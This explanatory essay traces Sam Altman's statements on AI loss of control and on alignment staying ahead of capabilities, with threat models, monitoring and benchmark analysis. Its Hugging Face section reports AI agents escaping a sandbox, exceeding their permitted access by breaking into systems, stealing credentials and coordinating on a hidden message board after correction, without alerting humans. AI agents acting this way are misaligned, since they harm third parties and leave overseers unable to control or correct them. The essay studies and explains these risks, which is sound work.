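# Sam Altman on losing control of AI and keeping alignment ahead of capabilities

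## The statements and where the "stay ahead" wording comes from

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. He has warned for more than a decade that advanced artificial intelligence could destroy humanity, and he leads one of the few companies with a realistic chance of building it. In his public statements, he has set the condition that progress in making AI systems safe must outpace progress in making them powerful. He stated versions of this condition in February and March 2023, and the strictest version on 13 September 2026, when he wrote that safety and alignment techniques need to "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities".

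### Altman and OpenAI at the start of 2023

According to *Sam Altman专访* (2026), an interview feature on the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), Altman left Stanford at 19 to found a company and at 28 took over Y Combinator, which funds start-ups. On 25 February 2015 he wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence might be the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Ten months later he and Elon Musk founded OpenAI.

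The company was little known outside its field until it released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed requests in ordinary prose. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) dates the release to 30 November 2022. The reception puzzled Altman. In January 2023 he said that outside developers had had access to the underlying model for about ten months, and that he had half expected one of them to build something similar first.

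GPT-4, a much stronger model, followed in March 2023. OpenAI had finished training it the previous summer and spent the months before release testing and adjusting it. So when Altman spoke in January and wrote in February, he already had access to a stronger model that OpenAI had not yet released.

### Alignment, capabilities and the other terms

Capabilities are what an AI system is able to do, whether or not anyone wants it to. Alignment means getting the system to try to do what people intend and value, including in situations that didn't come up in training. For example, the ability to write a persuasive letter is a capability, while a model's alignment determines whether it would use that skill to talk its user out of checking its work.

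OpenAI used "aligned" more narrowly in early 2023. Altman had sent a draft of an OpenAI post to Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to align very powerful AI. Soares later published *Comments on OpenAI's Planning for AGI and beyond*, which includes his remarks and passages from both the draft and the final post. The draft explained aligned models as ones that "reliably follow their users′ intentions". The final post kept the word "aligned" but dropped the explanation. A system could meet the draft's standard and still do great harm on behalf of a user with bad intentions.

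"Safety" includes alignment as well as protection against misuse, security against theft, and monitoring of running models. Altman switches freely between the two terms. His February 2023 sentence is about "safety progress", his March 2023 remark is about a "degree of alignment", and the 2026 post covers both. Loss of control, which this work is meant to prevent, is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems whose actions matter.

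OpenAI has defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) in two ways. Its February 2023 post described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Its older definition, which TIME quotes, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". An economist could at least try to apply the older definition as a test, which is harder with the newer one because it doesn't define "smarter". Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that when an interviewer put a version of the economic definition to Altman in September 2026, he accepted it but added that many people define AGI very differently, and that arguing over the exact line can hide how much is already happening.

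OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) defines superintelligence as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". According to the February post, progress will probably continue past the first AGI toward superintelligence, and the extraordinary risks come at that later stage.

The last term, RLHF, is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was OpenAI's main alignment method in 2023. Altman explained it to the podcaster Lex Fridman that March, as recorded in The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. OpenAI first trains a base model on a very large amount of text. The base model passes tests and contains a lot of knowledge, but it is hard to use. Human raters then compare two of its answers and choose the better one. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes rewarded behaviour more frequent,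 makes the model more likely to give the sort of answer that raters prefer.

Altman told Fridman that RLHF takes remarkably little data, and called it "how we align the model to what humans want it to do". He also said that researchers understood this step far less well than the training of the base model, and that it might not be mostly an alignment technique, since much of what it does is make the system more useful. RLHF also works only as well as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones.

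### What Altman said and signed in 2023

The 2023 record includes spoken answers Altman gave on the spot, posts he and colleagues drafted and revised, and one sentence that other people wrote and he signed.

In January, the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Altman on stage for StrictlyVC, a newsletter and event series about venture capital. An audience member asked for his best and worst cases for AI. Altman said the best case was so good that describing it made a person sound crazy, and the worst was "lights out for all of us". In the short term he worried more about what he called accidental misuse, in which somebody gets hold of a very powerful system, and he dismissed the idea of an AI that "wakes up and decides to be evil". He then said it was "impossible to overstate the importance of AI safety and alignment work" and that he wanted to see much more of it.

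In the same answer he complained that people talk about capabilities and alignment as if they were independent, when in his view they are "almost the same thing". He did not compare their speeds. He said the safest world was one with a "short timeline slow takeoff", in which the first AGI arrives soon but the passage from it to much stronger successors is gradual. He also distinguished AGI from self-driving cars and other narrow uses of AI, where engineers can adapt decades of experience with safety. He thought the field needed new processes and standards for AGI, because the stakes were so high and irreversible mistakes so easy to imagine. These quotations come from a lightly edited automatic transcript, so the wording may contain small errors.

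*Planning for AGI and beyond* appeared on OpenAI's website in February. It uses "we" throughout, but Soares treats it as Altman's own text, and Altman circulated the draft. It is the fullest statement of his position from that year. According to the post, OpenAI intends to release successively stronger systems so that people and institutions can adjust to each, and to become more cautious as the systems approach AGI. The post adds that some people in the field consider the risks of AGI fictitious, and that OpenAI would be delighted if they were right but will meanwhile "operate as if these risks are existential".

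The post says OpenAI will need new alignment techniques as its models grow more powerful, as well as tests to reveal when its current techniques are failing. It warns that, further ahead, "a misaligned superintelligent AGI could cause grievous harm to the world", and adds in the same sentence that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do so too. The post also contains the sentence about the ratio of safety progress to capability progress.

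OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March. In an ABC News television interview a few days later, Altman said people should be happy that OpenAI was a little scared of its own technology. The specific worries he named were large-scale disinformation and cyberattacks, which are harms that people cause using AI.

The conversation with Fridman was much longer and more technical. A transcript of the Lex Fridman Podcast (2023) is dated 25 March, but Altman says in it that GPT-4 came out that week, so they must have talked some days earlier. Fridman asked how much safety work had gone into the model. Altman answered that OpenAI had started giving GPT-4 to "red teams" as soon as training ended. Red teams try to make a system misbehave before the public can. He said the company had also run its own safety tests and built new ways to align the model. The result was far from perfect, he said, but it was still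 "the most capable and most aligned model that we've put out".

Fridman then asked what OpenAI had learned about solving the alignment problem. Altman replied that he did not think anyone had yet found "a way to align a super powerful system", but that OpenAI had RLHF, which worked at the current scale. This is perhaps his most useful admission of 2023, because it establishes a starting point. In the week of OpenAI's biggest release to date, he thought its main alignment method was adequate for the current model, but he had no method for the systems he expected to build later.

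On 16 May, Altman testified before a US Senate subcommittee in his first congressional hearing. He told the senators that if the technology went wrong, it could go quite wrong, and that OpenAI wanted to work with the government to prevent that. According to 虎嗅网, he also proposed a new agency that would license the most powerful AI models and withdraw licences when necessary. Six months later, OpenAI's board dismissed him without warning, but he returned to the post within days.

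On 22 May, Altman published *Governance of superintelligence* with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its then chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would surpass experts in most fields and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day. "Given the possibility of existential risk, we can't just be reactive," they wrote. Most of the post concerns coordination among developers and an international inspectorate. In two sentences on alignment, they wrote that the world needs the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe, and that this is "an open research question" that OpenAI and others were working hard on. This agrees with what Altman had told Fridman in conversation two months earlier.

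On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*. It reads in full, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The researcher David Krueger, then at the University of Cambridge, had suggested a one-sentence statement. Altman was one of several hundred signatories, along with Sutskever, the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of the rival companies Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

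The statement is the starkest text Altman signed that year, and also the least informative about his own views. It does not explain how extinction would happen or mention alignment, control of AI systems or the speed of development. Someone who feared engineered diseases and someone who feared a runaway superintelligence could both sign it in good conscience. It shows that in May 2023 Altman was willing to use the word "extinction" in public, alongside his competitors. Readers have to look to the posts and interviews for his reasons.

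### From "ratio" to "stay ahead"

The full sentence in the February post is "That said, it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases." It closes a paragraph that otherwise emphasizes the connection between safety and capabilities, arguing that the two often have to advance together, that treating them as separate subjects is a "false dichotomy", and that OpenAI's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models.

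In the draft Soares received, the quoted passage has those earlier lines but doesn't mention a ratio. Soares agreed that the two kinds of work are often connected, but objected that capabilities traditionally run far ahead of alignment. He thought that if capabilities work stopped at once, researchers would still need many years of alignment work to catch up. If developers continued at "the current capabilities/alignment ratio", or even a slightly better one, he predicted that "we die". The published post keeps the draft's sentences almost unchanged and adds the new sentence at the end.

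Soares's comment, or another like it, probably prompted the addition, but this is not proven. Soares does not take credit for the sentence, other readers may have raised the same point, and he withheld some parts of the draft at Altman's request. The published sentence is also weaker than his comment. Soares had written that a slightly better ratio would still be fatal, while Altman calls for an increase without specifying its size. Soares's general impression of the revisions was that Altman had cut and rephrased text to make room for more points of view, but had not changed his own mind on the important disagreements.

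While describing the work on GPT-4 in the interview with Fridman the following month, Altman said that one thing he cared about was "that our degree of alignment increases faster than our rate of capability progress". He expected this to become more important over time and thought OpenAI had made reasonable progress on it with GPT-4. Taken literally, the remark compares a degree with a rate, but its meaning is clear enough. It is the closest of his 2023 statements to the later wording.

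Neither OpenAI post from 2023 contains the "stay ahead" wording or the phrase "lose control". The closest line to "lose control" is in the February post, which says that "the future of humanity should be determined by humanity". Altman is not known to have used the "stay ahead" wording before September 2026.

In an interview that Axios (2026) published on 3 September, Altman discussed an incident in which a group of OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He said he suspected that from then on OpenAI would be "paced by how quickly we can make progress on alignment and safety". This is close to the final form of the idea, since Altman was now predicting that alignment would set the company's speed, whereas in 2023 he had described a trend he hoped to see.

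A few days later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman answered it on X. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) dates his statement to late on Sunday, 13 September, and a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026), gives the same day. Bloomberg's reporter noted that Altman was echoing Amodei's language, which is true of "pacing", but the words about staying ahead appear to be Altman's.

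The statements come from a passage in which Altman wrote that AI progress could go very badly in two ways. Humanity could lose control of the future to AI, or a single person, company or country could gain enormous power through it. He called the loss of control "unacceptable", declared OpenAI to be "unapologetically on Team Humanity", and insisted that AI should only ever serve people. The "stay ahead" wording follows from this concern. Scribner (2026), in *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, a short report for Axios, quotes seven words of the sentence, "stay ahead of progress in model capabilities". Scribner paraphrases the first half, writing that safety and alignment techniques "need to" do this. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, an article for the Indian newspaper Free Press Journal, paraphrases the same sentence with "must". The two reporters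 agree on the meaning, but a careful quotation would include only the seven words.

Kanchwala also quotes a second version from further down the statement, in which Altman phrased the requirement as a prohibition. He wrote that no amount of competitive pressure on American companies should justify recklessness or "let capabilities get ahead of alignment and monitoring". This version adds monitoring, which means watching what AI systems do and catching them when they misbehave. Altman addressed it to the whole industry as well as to OpenAI. He wrote that every leading lab has to give the public confidence that it is acting responsibly, and that there was "no reason any of us should come to work if we cannot". He added that by "pacing" he did not mean "stopping".

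The wording has continued to change. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman signed another OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". This wording measures AI capabilities against those of humans. Altman wrote on X the same day that the limits could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human capabilities grow.

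## What Altman means by losing control of AI

When Altman talks about AI going badly wrong, he may mean any of four dangers, only some of which involve losing control of an AI system. A misaligned system may act against the people who made it, for example by evading its restrictions or resisting shutdown. Someone using a powerful system may also cause harm, either unintentionally (accidental misuse) or on purpose (deliberate misuse), as when a criminal has an AI system break into a hospital's computers. In a gradual handover, people pass one decision after another to AI systems until they can no longer take those decisions back, even though no system has acted against them and nobody has meant any harm.

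Deliberate misuse differs from the other cases because someone is still in control. A criminal's AI system does what he wants, and it would be even more useful to him if it followed its users more faithfully. Accidental misuse is a borderline case. It becomes a loss of control if no one can stop the system once the mistake is discovered.

### Which danger he meant in 2023

Altman's best-known remark of that year, "lights out for all of us", is also the hardest to classify. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both*, dates the StrictlyVC event where he said it to 12 January. Altman gave no cause for that worst case. He went straight on to accidental misuse, his nearer worry, but broke off while describing it, so it is unclear whether the accident lies in how someone gets hold of a powerful system or in what they then do with it. The headline of PC Gamer's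 *CEO of OpenAI says misuse of artificial intelligence could be 'lights out'* combined the two remarks and presented misuse as a possible cause of the worst case, which Altman may believe but didn't say.

He then dismissed the idea of an AI that wakes up and decides to be evil. Most researchers who worry about misaligned systems don't hold that idea either. They worry that a system without malice will competently pursue the goal its training gave it, in ways its makers did not intend. The categories also overlap. If a thief steals a powerful model and runs it carelessly, its developer would call that misuse, but the damage may depend on how well aligned the model is.

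OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) lists misuse and drastic accidents among the risks of AGI. It names two further risks once superintelligence arrives. One is a misaligned superintelligence, which is a system acting against the people who built it. The other is an autocratic regime with superintelligence, which is deliberate misuse by a state. The post also expresses concern about too much concentration of power, including at OpenAI.

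The worries Altman described to ABC News in March were about deliberate misuse. His admission to Fridman that month about aligning very powerful systems was about misalignment, as were the lines on making superintelligence safe in the 22 May post. He gave no mechanism when he warned the Senate that the technology could go "quite wrong", and there is none in the one-sentence statement on extinction. None of these remarks describes a gradual handover. The closest is the line in the February post that humanity should determine its own future, which would rule out such a handover.

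### Handing over decisions little by little

Altman described that danger on 22 July 2025, in a public conversation with Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI CEO reveals dramatic cost reductions at Federal Reserve conference*, he sorted the risks of AI into three categories. In the first, an adversary gets superintelligence before others have built defences, and uses it to design a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. The second is "loss of control incidents", in which an AI system resists being shut down. Altman worried less about these than about the first category, and pointed to the amount of alignment research meant to prevent them. In the third, AI systems come to dominate society without anyone intending it.

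*Artificial Intelligence and Major Risks* quotes Altman's introduction to this last possibility, in which the models "kind of accidentally take over the world" and "never wake up". He was now describing a fear with the image of an AI waking up, which he had used to dismiss one in January 2023. Lifeboat Foundation's *Sam Altman’s worst-case AI scenario may already be here* adds that he imagined a society dependent on systems whose workings people "can't really understand", and thought this could happen "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". He had said that people were working to prevent the other two scenarios, but he gave no such reassurance about this one.

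Earlier in the conversation, Altman told a story that shows how such a handover could happen. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025), he repeats a remark that had stuck with him, that a company that failed to adopt AI might not "continue to exist as a business". A bank that held back would lose to a new bank that used AI for everything. Altman presented this as a story about adoption going better than he had expected. But if every bank reasons this way, each has a good reason to hand its work to AI, and no one ever decides whether banking as a whole should depend on it.

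He has also worried about AI changing people's minds. The notes to his Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), recorded that October, list accidental persuasion by AI as a bigger concern for him than an intentional takeover.

By November 2026, Altman's description of losing control included deliberate handovers. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'* quotes him on the Indian podcast *Figuring Out* warning that people might "intentionally or accidentally sort of cede control of the future" to far more capable systems and be unable to recover it. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that he made a similar remark to the New York Times on 18 November, saying control could pass to AI by accident or design. People might hand over control intentionally because they expect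 AI to govern better than they do. Altman called this a "terrible idea" and said Brockman agreed, although the two differ on the risks and safeguards.

In a post on X early that month, Altman wrote that OpenAI opposes any future in which people only perform tasks that AI systems decide to reward. In *Human control over AI is more than an engineering problem*, O'Shei (2026) replied that this future has arrived. O'Shei, who teaches app development at Université Paris 8, argues that developers who refuse AI coding tools lose their jobs to colleagues who use them, so software already sets the terms of reward. He gives no figures for such dismissals. Managers still choose what to reward, and a government or a company could change those rules, so this falls short of losing control. But his example shows the same competitive pressure as Altman's story about the banks, and OpenAI profits from that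 pressure.

### Two dangers and the path between them

In his post of 13 September 2026, Altman warned of two dangers, the loss of control to AI and the concentration of power. Scribner quotes him as saying that someone with extraordinarily powerful AI might "impress their worldview onto everyone else", and that the results "could be extremely dystopian". To avoid both dangers, Altman wrote, the world has to keep to a "narrow middle path" on which neither AI nor a small group of people holds too much control.

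Misaligned systems and gradual handovers both fall under losing control to AI, and deliberate misuse by the powerful falls under concentration of power. Accidental misuse, Altman's nearer-term worry in January 2023, doesn't clearly fit either category. The February 2023 post had already paired these two risks.

The path is narrow only if moving away from one danger brings people closer to the other. Altman had made that claim to the podcaster David Senra three weeks earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026) quotes him saying that some people are so nervous about AI escaping control that they "feel a need to protect the world" and would give up a lot of liberty for safety. He feared that this would leave AI in a few hands. SiliconANGLE took the remark as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei, who favours more regulation. Altman has a commercial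 interest in the argument, since OpenAI could lose customers if AI were tightly restricted. But in 2023 he proposed that the government license the most powerful models.

Whether he is right depends on the measure. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a Windows on Theory essay in which the OpenAI researcher Boaz Barak gives his own views, compares many such measures. Some increase control, such as restricting the strongest models to governments and trusted parties, keeping AI research secret, or limiting open models. These reduce the number of people who could misuse a dangerous system, but they also leave the most powerful systems to the few with access. Wide distribution has the opposite effects, and it makes mistakes harder to correct because a developer can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that training produced) after publishing them.

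Training AI models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately can also weaken human control over them. Barak shares the aim of preventing power grabs, but he points out that a system able to prevent one needs the autonomy to judge its users and act against them. He would not want an "AI Snowden" that leaks classified information on its own judgement, and he thinks a society that depends on heroism from its AI systems has already lost. He also doubts that such a model would judge well, since a model running in a classified facility has little information about the outside world and may have no way to tell whether its task is part of a coup.

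Other measures seem to help against both dangers. Barak wants the press, ordinary citizens and the bodies that oversee government to have strong AI systems of their own. An AI monitor could read far more documents than a human inspector could, and its operators could erase its memory afterwards, which makes it safer to show it secrets. Outside inspection of how AI companies use their models internally could also reveal misbehavior by a model or a company.

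Altman's claim therefore holds for restrictions on access and for AI guardians that act on their own judgement, but not for better oversight. Barak concludes that restrictions should be narrow and address specific, measurable risks. That advice works for loss of control only if the risk becomes measurable while people can still act on it. Barak expects some warning signs.

### Whether an aligned system could still be beyond control

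In September, Altman set a condition on alignment. On 30 November, he and Brockman argued for something more, limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. One reason for such limits is that alignment might fail without anyone noticing. The proposal also suggests a stronger argument, which would apply even if alignment succeeded completely:

1. People must remain in control of the future. Altman and Brockman would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender that control, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).
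2. To control a system, people need more than an off switch. They have to follow what the system is doing well enough to know when to use the switch. Altman and Brockman propose that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.
3. How well people can follow a system depends on the distance between its abilities and theirs. This is why the limits are relative, and why, as Landymore quotes Altman, they can rise "as human capabilities grow".
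4. Beyond a certain distance, people can no longer follow the system, whatever its motives.
5. So a perfectly aligned system could still be beyond human control.

The proposal supports the first three steps fairly directly. The claim that distance alone makes oversight fail is an inference from the proposal and the easiest step to dispute.

A defender of alignment would say the conclusion misdescribes an aligned system. Most people value being able to change their minds, so a perfectly aligned superintelligence would explain its plans in terms people could follow, wait for approval, and stop when told to. People also control many things they don't understand. A patient who can't assess a surgeon's technique can still ask for a second opinion, look up the results of earlier operations, or refuse the surgery.

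Barak's essay contains a technical version of the second opinion. He thinks current models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures are related to the task they were given. A model may cheat at its task or ignore an obvious constraint, but it doesn't secretly work toward an unrelated goal. If so, a model assigned to monitor another won't conspire with it, and the monitor can even be the more capable of the two. People could then oversee systems they couldn't follow unaided. Barak accepts that real scheming may appear in more capable models, which would undermine this arrangement.

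These are good replies while the gap is moderate. When it is very large, any second opinion comes from another AI system, and people have little independent basis for trusting any of them. If a stop command works only because the system is willing to obey, people have control only while it remains willing. The word "perfectly" also assumes something no developer can yet establish about a real system.

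Altman's worry about persuasion raises a further difficulty. An AI system that billions of people consult could gradually change what they want, without anyone planning it, and then give them what they now want. Every user would be getting what they asked for, but it would be hard to say whether people were still in control. People might also ask an obedient system to take over. Whether it complied or refused, a decision about human control would depend on how it interpreted its instructions.

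On this argument, alignment is necessary but not sufficient for controlling a very capable system. Developers could narrow the gap between alignment and control by counting a system as aligned only if people can continue to understand and correct it. Alignment would then be harder to achieve, and perhaps impossible for systems far enough beyond human abilities. By the same argument, a developer could meet Altman's September condition by keeping alignment ahead of capabilities and still face the November limit.

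### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, according to OpenAI's technical report, AI agents at the company broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face. An agent is a model set up to carry out tasks by using software tools. OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. It ran them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from the internet and from OpenAI's other systems, and had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. The agents got around the isolation, broke into OpenAI's research infrastructure, and attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI attributes most of the activity to the research model and describes the actions as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

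Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, traces the start of the trouble to May, using dates from a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference in August. On 7 May, OpenAI began training a new experimental model. The next day, it accidentally gave an agent an impossible task, which required a file from the internet that the agent couldn't reach. The agent discovered that it could save files on an internal server that stored software packages. A few days later, another agent that was missing a file it needed left a note on the server asking whether any other agent had it. More agents found notes on the server and began to reply.

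On 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI deleted the messages, cancelled the stolen credentials and fixed the security flaw, but by 8 July the agents had found another way to communicate. Over the following days they attacked OpenAI's infrastructure and Hugging Face, where they gained administrator access to several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the attack by autonomous AI agents, which it disclosed on 16 July. OpenAI then asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI itself had been affected. Three days later, OpenAI identified the attack on its own server. On 20 July it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that its investigation had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because the attackers had used them, and OpenAI then realised that the attackers were its own agents. A Fortune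 article on 27 July dated the escape to the previous week, but it happened earlier.

Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the breach. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the breach with a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. *The Hugging Face Incident*, a website that explains METR's data to a general audience, counts 1,206 agents with some involvement. The records of roughly 700 show evidence that they took part in the attack. At least twenty agents considered in their written reasoning whether they should take part in the attack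 or in other cheating. Three considered warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to do so.

The attack on Hugging Face comes closer to accidental misuse than to deliberate misuse. Nobody set out to attack the company, but OpenAI had capable models practising hacking with safeguards off. OpenAI reported that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe. If so, OpenAI had a means of control and didn't apply it where it was needed.

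The agents also acted against their makers by breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Their behaviour fits Barak's description of bounded misalignment, which he published on 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. They were trying to pass their tests and had no project of their own. Barak also hoped to use AI systems to monitor one another, but hundreds of these agents cooperated and none is known to have raised the alarm. This is indirect evidence against his hope, since nobody had assigned the agents to watch for misconduct.

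*Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), the Fortune article of 27 July, includes a sceptical response to Altman's recent podcast remark, "We are now, like, in the singularity", meaning the point at which AI surpasses people. Brian Jackson, a research director at the consultancy Info-Tech Research Group, said the singularity would also require AI to set its own goals and sustain itself, "and that didn't happen at all". He said the agents were working on a task that people had set, and OpenAI was still able to shut them down.

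Jackson's objection is stronger against the singularity claim than against loss of control, because an AI system that pursues an assigned goal past every restriction can do as much damage as one that chose the goal itself. His point about shutdown matters more. Loss of control can mean that people can no longer correct, stop or steer a system. OpenAI could still stop its agents, and in September it paused training of its most capable models after an agent escaped a training sandbox. But its attempt at correction on 4 July lasted four days, and for part of July it wasn't steering the agents because it didn't know what they were doing. The incident was a temporary loss of control, whereas Altman fears a permanent one.

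Altman's case doesn't depend on the incident. He had described AI that resists shutdown, and AI that society depends on without understanding it, a year before the agents broke out, and his November 2026 argument concerns systems far more capable than these agents. The incident least resembles a gradual handover, because nobody had given the agents authority over anything outside their tests. It does show how easily supervision can fall behind when a company runs thousands of agents, since OpenAI learned about some of its agents' actions from the company they had attacked.

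## What it means for alignment to stay ahead of capabilities

Altman's statements from 2023 and 2026 set different conditions, and an AI company could meet one while failing another. The statements can be read in at least three ways. In each reading, C is how capable a company's models are, and S is how well its safety work, including alignment, can handle those models.

The rate reading comes from the February 2023 post, where the goal was for the ratio of safety progress to capability progress to increase. If safety improves by ΔS and capabilities by ΔC in a given period, ΔS/ΔC should be higher than in the previous period. This can happen while safety is still poor and improving more slowly than capabilities, as when the ratio rises from 0.1 to 0.2. Altman's remark to Fridman a month later was stricter, because alignment that increases faster than capability means a ratio above 1.

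The level reading takes the September 2026 wording literally. One runner stays ahead of another by remaining further along the track, whatever their speeds, so S must never fall below C. The word "stay" also implies that alignment is already ahead.

On the threshold reading, alignment is ahead of capabilities when S ≥ R(C), where S is the level of safety and R(C) is the level that capability C requires. Altman has not put it in these terms, but this reading bears most directly on whether people lose control. A bridge must be strong enough to hold the lorries now crossing it, even if its strength has lately been growing faster than the traffic. Company policies that tie safeguards to measured capabilities use the same kind of condition.

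### A worked example

Suppose that R(C) = C²/20. The formula is invented, but the square expresses the plausible assumption that the need for safety grows faster than capability. A more capable model can do more damage and may be better at hiding it. Now suppose that a company builds three models in turn.

| Model | Capability (C) | Safety (S) | Required safety (C²/20) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
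| First | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Second | 30 | 28 | 45 | 17 |
| Third | 40 | 40 | 80 | 40 |

Between the first model and the second, the company gains 8 units of safety for 10 of capability, a ratio of 0.8. Between the second and the third it gains 12 for 10, a ratio of 1.2. This increase meets the goal in the February 2023 post. On the level reading, safety falls slightly behind capability with the second model and is even with it again by the third. Yet the third model needs 80 units of safety and has 40, whereas the first had exactly as much as it needed.

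This is because the curve gets steeper: near capability C, each further unit of capability raises the safety requirement by about C/10. Keeping up therefore takes 2 units of safety per unit of capability at 20, 3 at 30 and 4 at 40, and the company never came close to these ratios. Soares made the same kind of objection to the draft of the February post, since he expected a slightly better ratio to be fatal too.

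A company can also fail the February condition while every one of its models is safe enough. Suppose a second company starts from the same point and builds models of the same capability, but raises safety from 20 to 60 and then to 85. It gains 40 units and then 25, so its ratio falls from 4 to 2.5 and it fails the condition. But 60 exceeds the required 45, and 85 exceeds the required 80. This can't continue for long, because another 25 units would bring safety to 110 at capability 50, where the requirement is 125. If requirements really do grow faster than capability, the ratio has to rise eventually for models to stay safe. This is the best defence of Altman's 2023 sentence, although a company can meet the condition for years without being safe.

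The level and threshold readings also differ for weak models. At capability 10 the formula requires only 5 units of safety, so a model with 6 is safe enough even though it is behind on the level reading. A program that can't write working code, for example, needs no safeguards against writing malware. With this formula, the level reading is too strict below capability 20 and too lenient above it.

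Whether alignment stays ahead depends on the shape of R(C), which nobody knows for real systems. Someone who expects alignment failures to stay mild and related to the assigned task, as Barak thinks they are in current models, would draw a shallow curve, while someone who expects models to begin deceiving their overseers at some level of ability would draw a curve that changes abruptly at that level. Much of the disagreement about Altman's condition is probably about this curve.

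### Differential technological development

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed managing dangerous technologies through the relative speed of their development in *Existential Risks* (2002), before OpenAI existed. He argued that it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, and that a single breach of a ban on something like self-replicating nanobots could be terminal. But people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. His policy, which he called differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies".

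In his examples, defences against nanotechnology should be in place before many independent powers can use it to attack, and vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should come before biological weapons spread. These examples are closer to the threshold reading than to the ratio reading, because a vaccine programme that improves faster than the weapons programme still fails if the weapon arrives before the vaccine.

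*Existential Risks* also describes developments that advance offence and defence equally. Bostrom considered these neutral for security, unless responsible countries made them. This category matters for AI because many techniques make a model both safer and more useful. He included superintelligence among the technologies to hasten, because people would have to face its dangers eventually and it could help with other threats.

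Bostrom later applied the idea to AI in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It is harder to apply to AI than to germs and vaccines. A vaccine and a weapon are different objects, usually made by different people, whereas in AI the same company, and often the same training method, produces both the hazard and the protection.

### Why safety and capability have no common scale

The worked example assumes that 20 units of safety equal 20 units of capability, but no real test measures both in the same unit. This weakens the level reading most. If the first company doubled the numbers on its safety scale, it would score 40, 56 and 80 against capabilities of 20, 30 and 40, and would appear far ahead.

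The result of the rate reading can depend on which capability test is used, though not on the units. Doubling every safety score doubles both ratios, so the second is still larger. But if the same three models scored 20, 30 and 50 on another respectable capability test, the ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.6, even though that test ranks the models in the same order. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), which reviews safety benchmarks using measurement theory, treats comparable score differences as a condition of meaningful quantitative claims, and a ratio of progress is calculated entirely from score differences.

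The threshold reading needs no common scale. A developer can ask which safeguards a model with a particular capability needs, and how reliably they must work. The difficulty is then finding R(C), which is a large problem, but researchers can study it one capability at a time.

Safety is hard to measure even on its own scale. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. Three of the benchmarks covered the same 18 models but ranked them differently. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm, which measures how little of a harmful task an agent completes. It came last on one R-Judge score, the share of harmless records that a model correctly judges harmless. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at harm as safe, so a model may score well partly because it is incompetent.

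R-Judge's headline score has a different flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. Wang and colleagues also found an apparent trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm in their first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but it vanished once they had 18 models. A company that looked for a trend across a handful of its own models could easily see one that isn't there.

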